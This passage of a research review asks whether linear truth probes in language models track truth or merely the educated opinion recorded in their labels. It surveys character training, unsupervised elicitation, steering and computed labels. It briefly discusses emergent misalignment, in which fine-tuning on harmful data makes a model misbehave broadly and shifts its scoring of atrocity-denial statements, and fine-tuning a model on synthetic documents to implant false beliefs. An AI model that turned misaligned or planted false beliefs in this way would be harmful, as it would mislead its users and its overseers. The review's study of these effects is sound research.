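Open character training, a more thorough procedure, changed the model more. It distils a written description of the character's worldview into the model, then trains the model on its own reflections in character. The resulting models defended era-believed statements 62% of the time. The measured shift in their representation of truth depended on the method. When Sturgeon and colleagues refitted the probe to each new model, scores for era-believed statements rose by 0.20 relative to those for era-false ones. With the original probe, the relative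 rise was only 0.04, or 0.39 after they recalibrated its scale on the new model.

Whether this contrasts truth with opinion depends on the labels, which language models supplied. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the statements and Claude Opus 4.7 helped audit them. For Darwin's era-believed statements, the prompt specified claims that are "Objectively FALSE by modern scientific/historical consensus" and that he would have believed in about 1882, and it excluded anything still debatable today. The "false" and "believed" labels therefore reflect Claude's judgment of what the present consensus rejects and what Darwin accepted.

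Models, like people, can be wrong about past opinion. For example, many people think the Earth was believed to be flat by educated medieval Europeans, who in fact knew it was round. If Claude wrote a statement based on a misconception like this, and the model under study had learned the same misconception, the experiment would confirm the mistake.

So the experiment compares present consensus with past consensus, much like the earlier example of epidemiologists labelling Victorian medical claims. It is good evidence that the probe doesn't track the opinions of Darwin's contemporaries. But the probe could still track the opinions of people today, because a prompt that defines falsehood by the present consensus can't be used to request statements on which that consensus is wrong.

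Elsewhere in the same study, "true" also has a moral meaning. Sturgeon and colleagues examined emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. They had another model, Kimi K2.6, write pairs of statements, and told it that the true one should be "the factually correct / morally aligned / good stance". One statement labelled true is "Torture is universally prohibited and morally reprehensible in all circumstances." Nobody checked the labels separately. The researchers point out that truth probes separated the pairs with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99, but a probe that responded to moral approval might do that too.

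The largest shift was in statements denying atrocities such as the Holocaust, a category whose labels mostly record historical facts. In the misaligned Llama model, these statements moved 0.29 of the way from false to true, while ordinary factual falsehoods moved by 0.01. The training had changed how the probe scored the denials, although historians' views of them had not changed.

### Falsehoods implanted as facts

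The text a model learns from usually says when a historical belief is out of date. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) left out that warning in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat a false claim as established, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible news items to gravity following an inverse cube law. One was that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers knew which version was false because they had made it up.

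They fitted an ordinary truth probe on general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted claims, and confirmed that it worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. On the altered models, the probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were mainly the most blatant falsehoods. The facts themselves had not changed (cakes still bake at 350°F), so its classifications reflected the content of the documents.

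In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that could expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They fitted a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, using the correct labels, and tested it on the remaining one. This probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that date.

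Even the successes may not mean that the model represented the claims as false. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which may have revealed that they were synthetic.

The stricter probe depended on labels from someone who knew which claims were false. If the labellers shared a natural misconception, nobody could provide those labels. Researchers would have only the ordinary probe, which was fitted to unrelated facts and mostly classified the documents' claims as true.

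*Social Priors* reports a similar effect for claims that nobody had labelled true or false. The researchers trained copies of one model on four sets of documents, each giving a different main reason why people use AI assistants: to help others, to exploit them, to pursue their own legitimate goals, or just to get a task done. In each copy, a truth direction fitted beforehand on cities and Spanish translations scored the account that copy was trained on as more true than the other three. At most one of the four accounts can be right, so in at least three copies the direction scored a false account highest.

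### Changing what counts as true

Experiments can also change the labels and leave the model unchanged. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) took activations from 16 models for Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about cities, medicines and words. They fitted a probe to separate the true statements from everything else. Then they relabeled an additional group of statements as "true" and refitted the probe on the same activations.

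In one version, the extra group consisted of statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". With this group added, the probe's classification changed for about 5% of the true statements about cities, 12% about medicines and 41% about words. Across all 16 models combined, the original probe had classified 6,915 true definitions as true, and the new one rejected 3,233 of them. Adding fictional statements instead, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", changed only about 1% of classifications for cities and medicines and 9% for words.

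Dies and colleagues interpret the changes as a weakness in how models encode truth, especially for unfamiliar content. Much of the change may have a simpler explanation. Their measurements show that nonsense definitions lie fairly close to true ones in activation space, so a probe that has to classify the nonsense as true must change direction a lot, and it then misses some of the true definitions. On either explanation, the same activations support different "truth directions", and the person who writes the labels chooses between them, which made little difference for cities but a large one for word definitions.

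The relabelling doesn't reflect a real difference of opinion, because nobody thinks "Dostab is a scencer" is true. A more informative experiment would swap one group's labels for another's on disputed claims and measure how far the direction turns. Dies and colleagues suggest studying disputed claims in future work.

### Truth as what most of the text says

Slocum and colleagues changed a model's truth representation by adding documents. Training text might form that representation in the first place, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose how in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They describe the notion of truth that models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data".

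Their hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text says that the moon landing was a hoax, it's more likely to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the next one better.

They tested this in an artificial world where each training example has four parts: a subject, its attribute, another subject and another attribute. An example might be "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the program picks both at random. A model can predict the last attribute better if it works out from the first pair which kind of example it is reading. With very many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is

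H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is largest, at one bit, when half of the examples are true. When 99% are true, it is only about 0.08 bits.

Even that small reward was enough for a one-layer model to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones. Trained on 99% true examples, the model memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 steps. For thousands of steps after that, it kept predicting the correct attribute even after a false pair. At around 7,500 steps, a linear probe became able to separate its activations for true and false examples, and the model began to lower its confidence after a false pair.

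The researchers traced how this works. The model retrieves the attribute it predicts for the subject and subtracts the one that appears in the text. Matching attributes largely cancel out, which leaves a shorter vector than when they differ and both remain. The model then normalises the vector's length, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

Evidence that real text has the required pattern is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was certain to have happened. Pairs of "certain-false" events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label marks events that the article presents as not having happened. An accurate report that two companies did not merge would count, so the result is weak evidence that false claims cluster.

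An experiment with Llama 3 8B supports the hypothesis better. After two false sentences, the model assigned the correct answer less than a quarter of the probability it did after two true ones.

In the artificial world, the answer given by most examples always counts as true. If most of the examples had given London as the capital of France, the model would have memorised London, and the same mechanism would have marked Paris as false. A direction that matches truth labels could therefore arise from agreement in the text alone. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that theirs is only one possible mechanism, and that real models are much more complicated.

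A model trained on real text might also do better than the majority. Texts that correctly say a camel's hump contains fat probably get other facts right too. A model that tracks which texts are reliable could learn to favour them, even if careless texts outnumber them. Its truth direction would then follow what reliable texts say, which would be closer to the truth than a simple majority but also close to the educated opinion that most truth labels record.

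### How agreement hides a difference

If truth and educated opinion differ on only a few statements, an experiment can easily miss a difference between probes that track them. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Masked by Consensus* while testing whether a language model's activations contain information about its own performance that no other model's activations contain. They fitted probes to predict whether a given model will answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations on the question or a different model's.

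On full sets of questions, the model's own activations offered little or no advantage over another model's. The other model's activations did about as well for two of the three models studied in factual tasks, and for all three in mathematics. This could mean that models have no private information about what they know.

But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that uses Gemma's activations to predict whether Gemma will be right is therefore usually correct about Llama as well, without any information specific to Llama.

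Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not refit the probes, because on these questions each model's result is the reverse of the other's, and a new probe could have exploited that. A model's own activations now had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. They still had no such advantage in mathematics, perhaps because the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on the problem than on what a particular model has memorised.

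The factual advantage was real but small, closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect score. A later version of the test added a larger model to the comparison. In that version, Gemma's results on TriviaQA quiz questions imply an AUC of about 0.53 with its own activations and 0.50 with the best alternative. All the probes did much worse on the disputed questions than on the full sets.

The same arithmetic makes overall accuracy even less informative for truth probes. Suppose two probes perform equally well except on disputed items, where one is right 60% of the time and the other 40%. If disputed items make up 20% of the dataset, the probes' overall accuracies differ by four percentage points. If the only disputed items are the one statement in a hundred that educated opinion gets wrong, the difference is 0.2 points, which is less than the effect of choosing a slightly different layer.

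Ashuach and colleagues could pick out the disputed questions because they had an answer key to check which model was right. To compare truth with educated opinion, a researcher would need an answer key that is right where educated opinion is wrong.

### From planted opinions to ordinary labels

Probes distinguished truth from opinion in some of these experiments but not in others, and the way the text presented the opinion may explain the difference. The probes mostly did not classify a falsehood as true when the text attributed it to a character, such as Bob or Darwin, but they mostly did when documents stated it as fact.

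Prompts show the same pattern. Slocum and colleagues also wrote system prompts to convince the model of false claims, and with the best prompts, the ordinary probe classified most of the claims as true. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted the same model to play historical characters and did not find this effect. The two teams used different probes, layers and statements, so the comparison is only suggestive.

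If this holds, it is discouraging for anyone who hopes a truth probe will correct today's experts. Textbooks and encyclopaedias mostly state what educated people believe as fact, without attributing it to anyone. A mistake in them would reach a model in much the same form as the claim about cakes, so a probe would probably classify it as true.

The experiments show that a probe can separate two sources of answers when researchers know both sets of answers, but they don't show which source the labels in an ordinary dataset resemble. CommonClaim's labels, for example, are probably right about most statements but repeat misconceptions that the contractors shared, so they partly resemble Alice's answers and partly Bob's.

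Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as its errors are unrelated to theirs. Researchers can't use labels from the same people to check whether the errors are unrelated.

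## Evidence that relies less on labels

Some methods at least partly avoid this problem by fitting probes without labels or by testing them on something other than agreement with labels. For each method, we need to know which steps still depend on someone's judgment of what is true.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues based contrast-consistent search on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a clear question. They turn each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The most obvious difference between the model's activations for the two texts comes from the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from the activation for each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Much of the remaining difference should reflect which answer is correct.

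A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Fitting means finding the weights that minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term favours probes that put one of the two probabilities near 0. Here are some possible outputs for the question about cats.

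| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The formula contains no labels, so it can't tell the first row from the second, which says that cats are not mammals.

Burns and colleagues' method averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. They also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. The probe was therefore not just detecting what the model was about to output.

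As with any probe, researchers still need labels to choose which side means "true" and to score the results. Burns and colleagues also used labels earlier, to balance each dataset so that both answers were equally common. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this balancing, using correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Performance fell significantly when they fitted the probes only on correct solutions, but to their surprise it stayed about the same or improved when they used only incorrect ones. Someone with truly unlabelled data wouldn't know which case they were in. The researchers also chose which layer to read by checking where the method worked best on the original problems, and that check needs labels too.

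### Alice's opinion

The main criticism of contrast-consistent search is that truth is only one of many features that satisfy it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes/no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Take any such feature h, for example whether a question contains the letter z, and define

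p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

If h is 1, the first term of the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the second is min(1, 0)² = 0. If h is 0, both terms are again zero. The feature could also be "most people would answer yes to this question".

The theorem shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe could compute the feature or that fitting would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" to the end of half the film reviews in a set and "Shed" to the end of the other half. The probes were meant to classify each review as positive or negative, but their accuracy fell to chance. Many had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly.

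This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same added word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both the same probability and have a high loss. A participant in the discussion of a blog post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues suggested that the model also encodes the combination of the two words, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". This combination differs within each pair, and subtracting the averages doesn't remove it.

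A more realistic version introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees. Each review was followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's stated opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Logistic regression with labels still worked well, so the information about the review was still present. With a model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her view several times for the effect to be as clear.

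Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could have succeeded by detecting whether two words match, since each text contains Alice's verdict and then an answer. This is a simpler explanation than that the probes found what Alice believes. The experiment shows that these methods can miss the truth when something else is more prominent, but it is weaker evidence that they found a representation of somebody's beliefs.

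Word matching is a less likely explanation for the results of another of their experiments, in which Alice sorts texts by topic but always gets companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt includes her answers to earlier examples but not her answer for the text being classified. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct topic. The researchers also tried to find probes that followed the mistaken beliefs of political groups, but got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They say the model may have been too weak or their code may have had a bug, and most of them still think their original hypothesis is 90–95% likely to be right.

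Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns and colleagues about how many belief-like features a model has. If there are only a few, researchers could find them all and work out which one represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people all help to predict text from the internet. Negating a statement reverses whether each of these groups or people would believe it, just as it reverses whether the statement is true, so all of these features would pass a test based on negation. Farquhar and colleagues say they would change their minds if someone showed that models encode their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of people they simulate.

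### Later unsupervised methods

A newer method adds a stronger requirement than negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable, which means that it can guess each label from all the others. They give a set of labels the score

U = α · P − I

where P is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given the rest, I is the number of contradictions, and α is a weight. The search starts with about eight randomly labelled statements. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions this causes, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced. No probe is involved.

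On TruthfulQA, this method reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for contrast-consistent search and 92.0% for training on the benchmark's own labels. The result was so close to training on the real labels that the researchers suspected a mistake, so they copied the data into a new file without labels and ran the method again. However, "what a careful fact-checker would say" is also a coherent concept that a model could use to predict one label from another. Because TruthfulQA's answers come from careful people checking sources, the score can't show whether the method found that concept or truth.

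Another of their experiments comes closer to separating fact from opinion. The task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written, and the labels came from the bloggers' own reports of their gender. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, and the unsupervised method about 80%. If the method had only reproduced what typical readers would guess, it should have scored close to 60%. It therefore seems to have recovered something the annotators didn't know, although Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the model saw some of the test data during its original training. Labels based on the annotators' majority vote would have hidden the method's advantage by counting many of its correct answers as mistakes.

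The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. For truth, the prominent concept would presumably include any mistakes the model has absorbed from educated opinion.

Canavan and colleagues tested a range of methods on modified datasets and found that other features can also be more prominent than truth. In one dataset, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

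Canavan and colleagues also used political claims labelled for both factual correctness, by the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, the outputs of nearly every method that wasn't given labels for these claims matched the political labels more closely. The exceptions were ensembles, which combine many directions along which the activations vary, but these weren't reliable on the other datasets. Adding a fix from Laurito and colleagues, which groups similar pairs of activations and normalises each group separately, didn't change the conclusions.

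Without labels for political leaning, they could not have seen that the methods were following it. They warn that such failures may go unnoticed where no trustworthy labels exist, which is where people would most want to use an unsupervised method.

### Coherence when nobody knows the answer

Researchers can test whether a probe's outputs are coherent without knowing which statements are true. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows whether it is odd or even, but it must be one or the other, so the probabilities for "odd" and "even" should add up to 1, and "odd or even" should get a probability close to 1. Rephrasing a statement also shouldn't change its probability, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same probability as "the dog is to the left of the cup".

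Herrmann and Levinstein think that coherence is too weak to identify beliefs, because other properties also satisfy it. One of their examples is "believed by most Westerners". This property is coherent under negation if everybody has an opinion and there are no ties, since a majority that accepts a statement rejects its negation. It isn't always coherent for more complicated sentences. Suppose a population consists of three equal groups, where one accepts both A and B, one accepts only A, and one accepts only B. Then most people accept A and most accept B, but only a third accept "A and B".

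| Group | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Second | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Third | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Even when each person's views are consistent, a majority can accept A, accept B and reject "A and B". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A probe whose verdicts matched majority opinion could therefore give inconsistent verdicts, and testing it on enough combinations of statements might reveal this.

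The statements in truth datasets are mostly too uncontroversial for such a test to work. If 99% of people accept each statement, then each one joined with "and" adds at most one percentage point to the share of people who reject the whole sentence. A majority could reject it only if it contained at least 51 statements, and a probe might fail on a sentence that long because the model can't process it well.

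With more controversial statements, the difficulty is that probabilities can look like the discursive dilemma. A person who is 60% confident in each of two unrelated statements should be only 36% confident that both are true. If we count anything above 50% as "true", this perfectly coherent person also accepts A and B separately but not together. In the table, the shares of people who accept A, B and "A and B" are two thirds, two thirds and one third, and these are coherent probabilities too. This holds generally if everyone has a consistent opinion on every statement, because the share of people who accept a statement is then the chance that a randomly chosen person does. A probe whose scores followed those shares would pass every test of this kind. The test would catch only a probe that turned narrow majorities into confident verdicts, for example by giving A and B 0.95 each and "A and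 B" 0.05. (With the first two at 0.95, the third can't be below 0.90.)

Questions on which people have no opinion are more useful. Hardly anyone believes either "the number of stars is even" or "the number of stars is odd". A probe that tracked how many people believe a statement would give both a probability near 0, and the loss for this pair would be about 1. A probe that tracked the model's own uncertainty should give each about 0.5. This test could therefore show, without labels, that a probe doesn't track how many people believe a statement. But it couldn't rule out a probe that tracks how confident a sensible, well-informed person would be, because such a person would also be 50% confident in each.

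Existing methods would probably struggle with such questions. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, hoping that the value judgments would get scores in the middle, but the methods gave them scores about as extreme as those for mathematics. This was true even of some methods that separated correct from incorrect solutions well.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of coherence by measuring how probes respond to context. They gave models a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". The premise should raise the probability that the probe assigns to the hypothesis, but replacing the premise with random characters should remove that effect. Suppose the probability is 0.4 for the hypothesis alone, 0.8 after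 the premise and 0.5 after random characters. The random characters then have a quarter of the premise's effect, so the probe's error score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

Calculating this score requires no truth labels. Schouten and colleagues found that probes generally responded to relevant context, but irrelevant context often changed their outputs too. The score is good for finding faulty probes, but it does little to separate truth from opinion, because people also know that random characters have no bearing on whether children are wet. The researchers acknowledge that the beliefs they measure may just be commonly held.

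### Transfer to another topic

If a probe learns from statements about one subject and works on another, it probably hasn't just learned some peculiarity of the first dataset. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. In their two larger models, the probes were more than 95% accurate on this test with each of three fitting methods.

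The choice of subjects makes this more impressive than it might look. Arithmetic supplied the labels for fitting, so nobody's opinion about Spanish affected the direction. The wording of the statements can't explain the result either, according to the October 2026 reanalysis in *How High Is 0.6?*. Its wording-only baseline was 97–99% accurate within the number datasets, so a high score there tells us almost nothing about the model's activations. When trained on the same numbers and tested on Spanish, the baseline scored 49%, compared with 97% for the published probes. The probes therefore covered

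(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

or 94% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score.

This kind of transfer is strong evidence that true statements about numbers and Spanish share a general feature. That feature could still be acceptance by informed people, who make almost no mistakes about either subject. To tell truth from acceptance, one would have to fit a probe on arithmetic and test it on statements that informed people get wrong.

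In the closest experiment so far, Canavan and colleagues fitted a probe to an 8-billion-parameter model using Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, then applied it to the PolitiFact claims. The probe's outputs agreed more with the claims' political leaning than with the fact-checkers' verdicts. A feature that works for numbers and Spanish words may therefore not extend to politics, at least in a model of that size.

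### Changing the model's activations

A probe could find information that the model never uses. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore also require that a belief affect what the model does, and suggest testing this by changing the activations. Suppose someone who wants to stay dry asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. If it recommends the newspaper after we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

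Marks and Tegmark tried a simpler version. They gave a model two Spanish translations marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third for it to judge. For a false statement, they added the truth direction to the relevant activations, scaled to turn an average false statement into an average true one. For a true statement, they subtracted it. Let D be the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, they measured success as

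(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model classified false statements as true with the same confidence as it did true statements. These are some results for mass-mean directions.

| Direction fitted on | False to true, 13B model | True to false, 13B model | False to true, 70B model | True to false, 70B model |
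|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The cities direction had a large effect on judgments about Spanish, so the model's answers seem to depend on something along that direction. High accuracy alone couldn't have shown this, because logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about as well, yet its direction from the same city statements scored only 0.33 and 0.52 in the smaller model.

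However, the last row shows that a direction can be effective without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark obtained this direction by comparing likely and unlikely endings to text that made no factual claims. In the smaller model, it made false statements look true far more effectively than the direction from number comparisons did. They suggest this may be because likely statements in the Spanish dataset are nearly always true.

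Whether these interventions count as successes depends on labels. Marks's judgments about Spanish determined which statements the researchers pushed towards true and which towards false. They then measured success by whether the model produced the word "TRUE" in a prompt where somebody had already labelled two statements. A model trained on human writing will tend to continue such a prompt as its writer would. If the direction represented what educated people accept rather than what is true, pushing along it should change the answer in the same way.

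Schouten and colleagues test a probe's direction without relying on the word "TRUE". They move the representation of a premise along that direction and check whether the representation of a hypothesis moves along it too. For example, pushing "Four children are playing in some water" towards false should make "The children are wet" less probable. Their results suggest that models use the direction when they draw such inferences. Labels still determine which way the hypothesis should move, but they record whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, so nobody has to know whether either sentence is true.

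These interventions still can't separate truth from educated opinion, because educated people would draw the same inferences. The umbrella test could separate them if researchers chose a practical problem where the accepted answer fails, then checked whether pushing the model's representation of that answer towards false improved the outcome. They would need to measure the outcome in a way that didn't depend on the same opinion.

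## Labels produced by computation

For some statements, a calculation gives an answer that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the statement. A program can compare two numbers, replay a game or check a proof without asking a person whether the statement is true. The result is a computed label. (A program that merely looks up an expert's verdict doesn't produce one in this sense, because the verdict is still the expert's.)

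Computing labels replaces human judgment only about whether each individual statement is true. People still choose the statements, set the rules, write the program, and judge whether its formal version of a statement means the same as the English sentence. A mistake in any of these steps can make a label wrong, and does the most harm when people already believe the wrong answer.

### From a sentence to a label

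"Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is one of Marks and Tegmark's statements. A program could produce and label it as follows:

1. A researcher decides to test comparisons and picks a range of numbers.
2. The researcher writes the template "x is larger than y" and decides that "larger" means the relation programmers write as >.
3. The program draws 61 and 74 and spells them out, using a spelling rule that somebody wrote.
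4. The program evaluates 61 > 74 and records the result, "false".

People make decisions in steps 1 to 3 but not in step 4. Opinion could enter at step 2. For example, the program would label "Minus seventy-four is larger than minus sixty-one" false, while someone who takes "larger" to mean "bigger in size" might call it true. Using only positive numbers avoids this problem. A faulty spelling rule that printed "sixty-one" for 71 would also cause wrong labels, but they wouldn't match anybody's beliefs.

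A theorem needs more steps. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that Lean checks such a proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

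The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. In words, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The English version doesn't mention 1 because the zeta function has no value there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's contributors had to assign one and then exclude s = 1 from the statement. These were human decisions, but they weren't about where the zeros are.

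The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks.

| Check | How people carried it out | What they still had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement means what the English one means | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted Mathlib's version | The match itself |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it | Almost nothing |
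| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version | Which version to compare it with |
| The proof is valid | Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted it | Which axioms and rules of logic to accept |

Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 files that compiled without errors and reports that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

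Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority because he hasn't worked through them himself. That is fair, but the authority is unusual because the people who wrote Lean's checkers did not judge any claims about the zeta function, and their programs would reject a faulty proof even of something they all believed.

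Checking that the formal statement matches the English one is harder to automate. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all compile, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposes two of the tricks, and rechecking the proof exposes another. Three pass every automatic check because they tamper with definitions or types, and only someone who reads those definitions will notice.

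Even in honest work, the code can check a different statement from the one being labelled. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count from the Xena Project, a group that teaches mathematicians to use Lean. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. But if someone had labelled all 290 main theorems "true, checked in Lean", about 13% of those labels would not have been produced by computation.

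### Whether a mistake would match human opinion

Computed labels differ in how likely their mistakes are to agree with people's beliefs.

| Procedure | A likely mistake | Would it match opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A faulty rule for spelling numbers | Hardly ever |
| Running a program | Using the wrong version of the language | Occasionally |
| Replaying a game, or searching all its positions | A bug in a rare rule | Hardly ever |
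| Checking a proof | A definition that doesn't fit the English sentence | Sometimes |
| Scoring positions with values set by experts | A piece that the experts overvalue | Yes |

A researcher can label the statement "In Python, round(2.5) gives 3" by running the code. Many people would call it true, because schools teach children to round halves up. Python 3 gives 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but Python 2 gave 3. The label therefore depends on which version the researcher runs, unless the statement names one. Python's designers chose the rounding rule, but after that their opinion about a particular expression did not affect its output.

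Since the nineteenth century, chess books had taught that a player with a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain defensive position. In 1983, the computer scientist Ken Thompson worked backwards from every checkmate with these pieces and found that the bishops win, though it can take dozens of moves. A bug in his program might have mishandled some rare move, but it was unlikely to reproduce a mistake from an old textbook. Many older chess programs were less independent of human judgment, because they judged a position by adding up point values for the pieces, which their programmers took from strong players. A label such as "White is better here" from one of these programs would repeat those players' mistakes.

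The best-known probes with computed labels also come from a board game. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello games, which listed the moves but didn't show the board or give the rules. They fitted probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. A program that replayed the moves supplied the labels. For a model trained on random legal games, the best probes misclassified only about 2% of the squares. When the researchers changed the activations to flip a disc, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board couldn't occur in a real game.

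These probes could not have tracked human opinion about the board, because the random games contained no opinions. If the program had a bug, say one diagonal on which it never flipped discs, the training games would have had the same bug. The labels would then have been right about the game that the model had learned, even if it wasn't quite Othello. The experiment shows that a model can represent facts that were never stated in text, but it doesn't test whether a probe follows truth or opinion, because there was no rival opinion to follow.

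The Othello work also shows that the choice of labels can greatly affect a probe's accuracy even when it introduces no errors. Li and colleagues got good results with small neural networks, but their linear probes misread about a fifth of the squares. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "the current player's" and "the opponent's", and linear probes then read the board almost perfectly. Both sets of labels were correct, but the model represented the board in terms of whose turn it was rather than by colour.

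If a machine-checked proof shows that a formal statement is false when everyone expected it to be true, people will search the definitions for an error. If the result is as expected, they may stop looking. The remaining errors would then tend to produce labels that agree with expert opinion, even though nothing in the checker favours it. Labels for surprising results are therefore probably more reliable.

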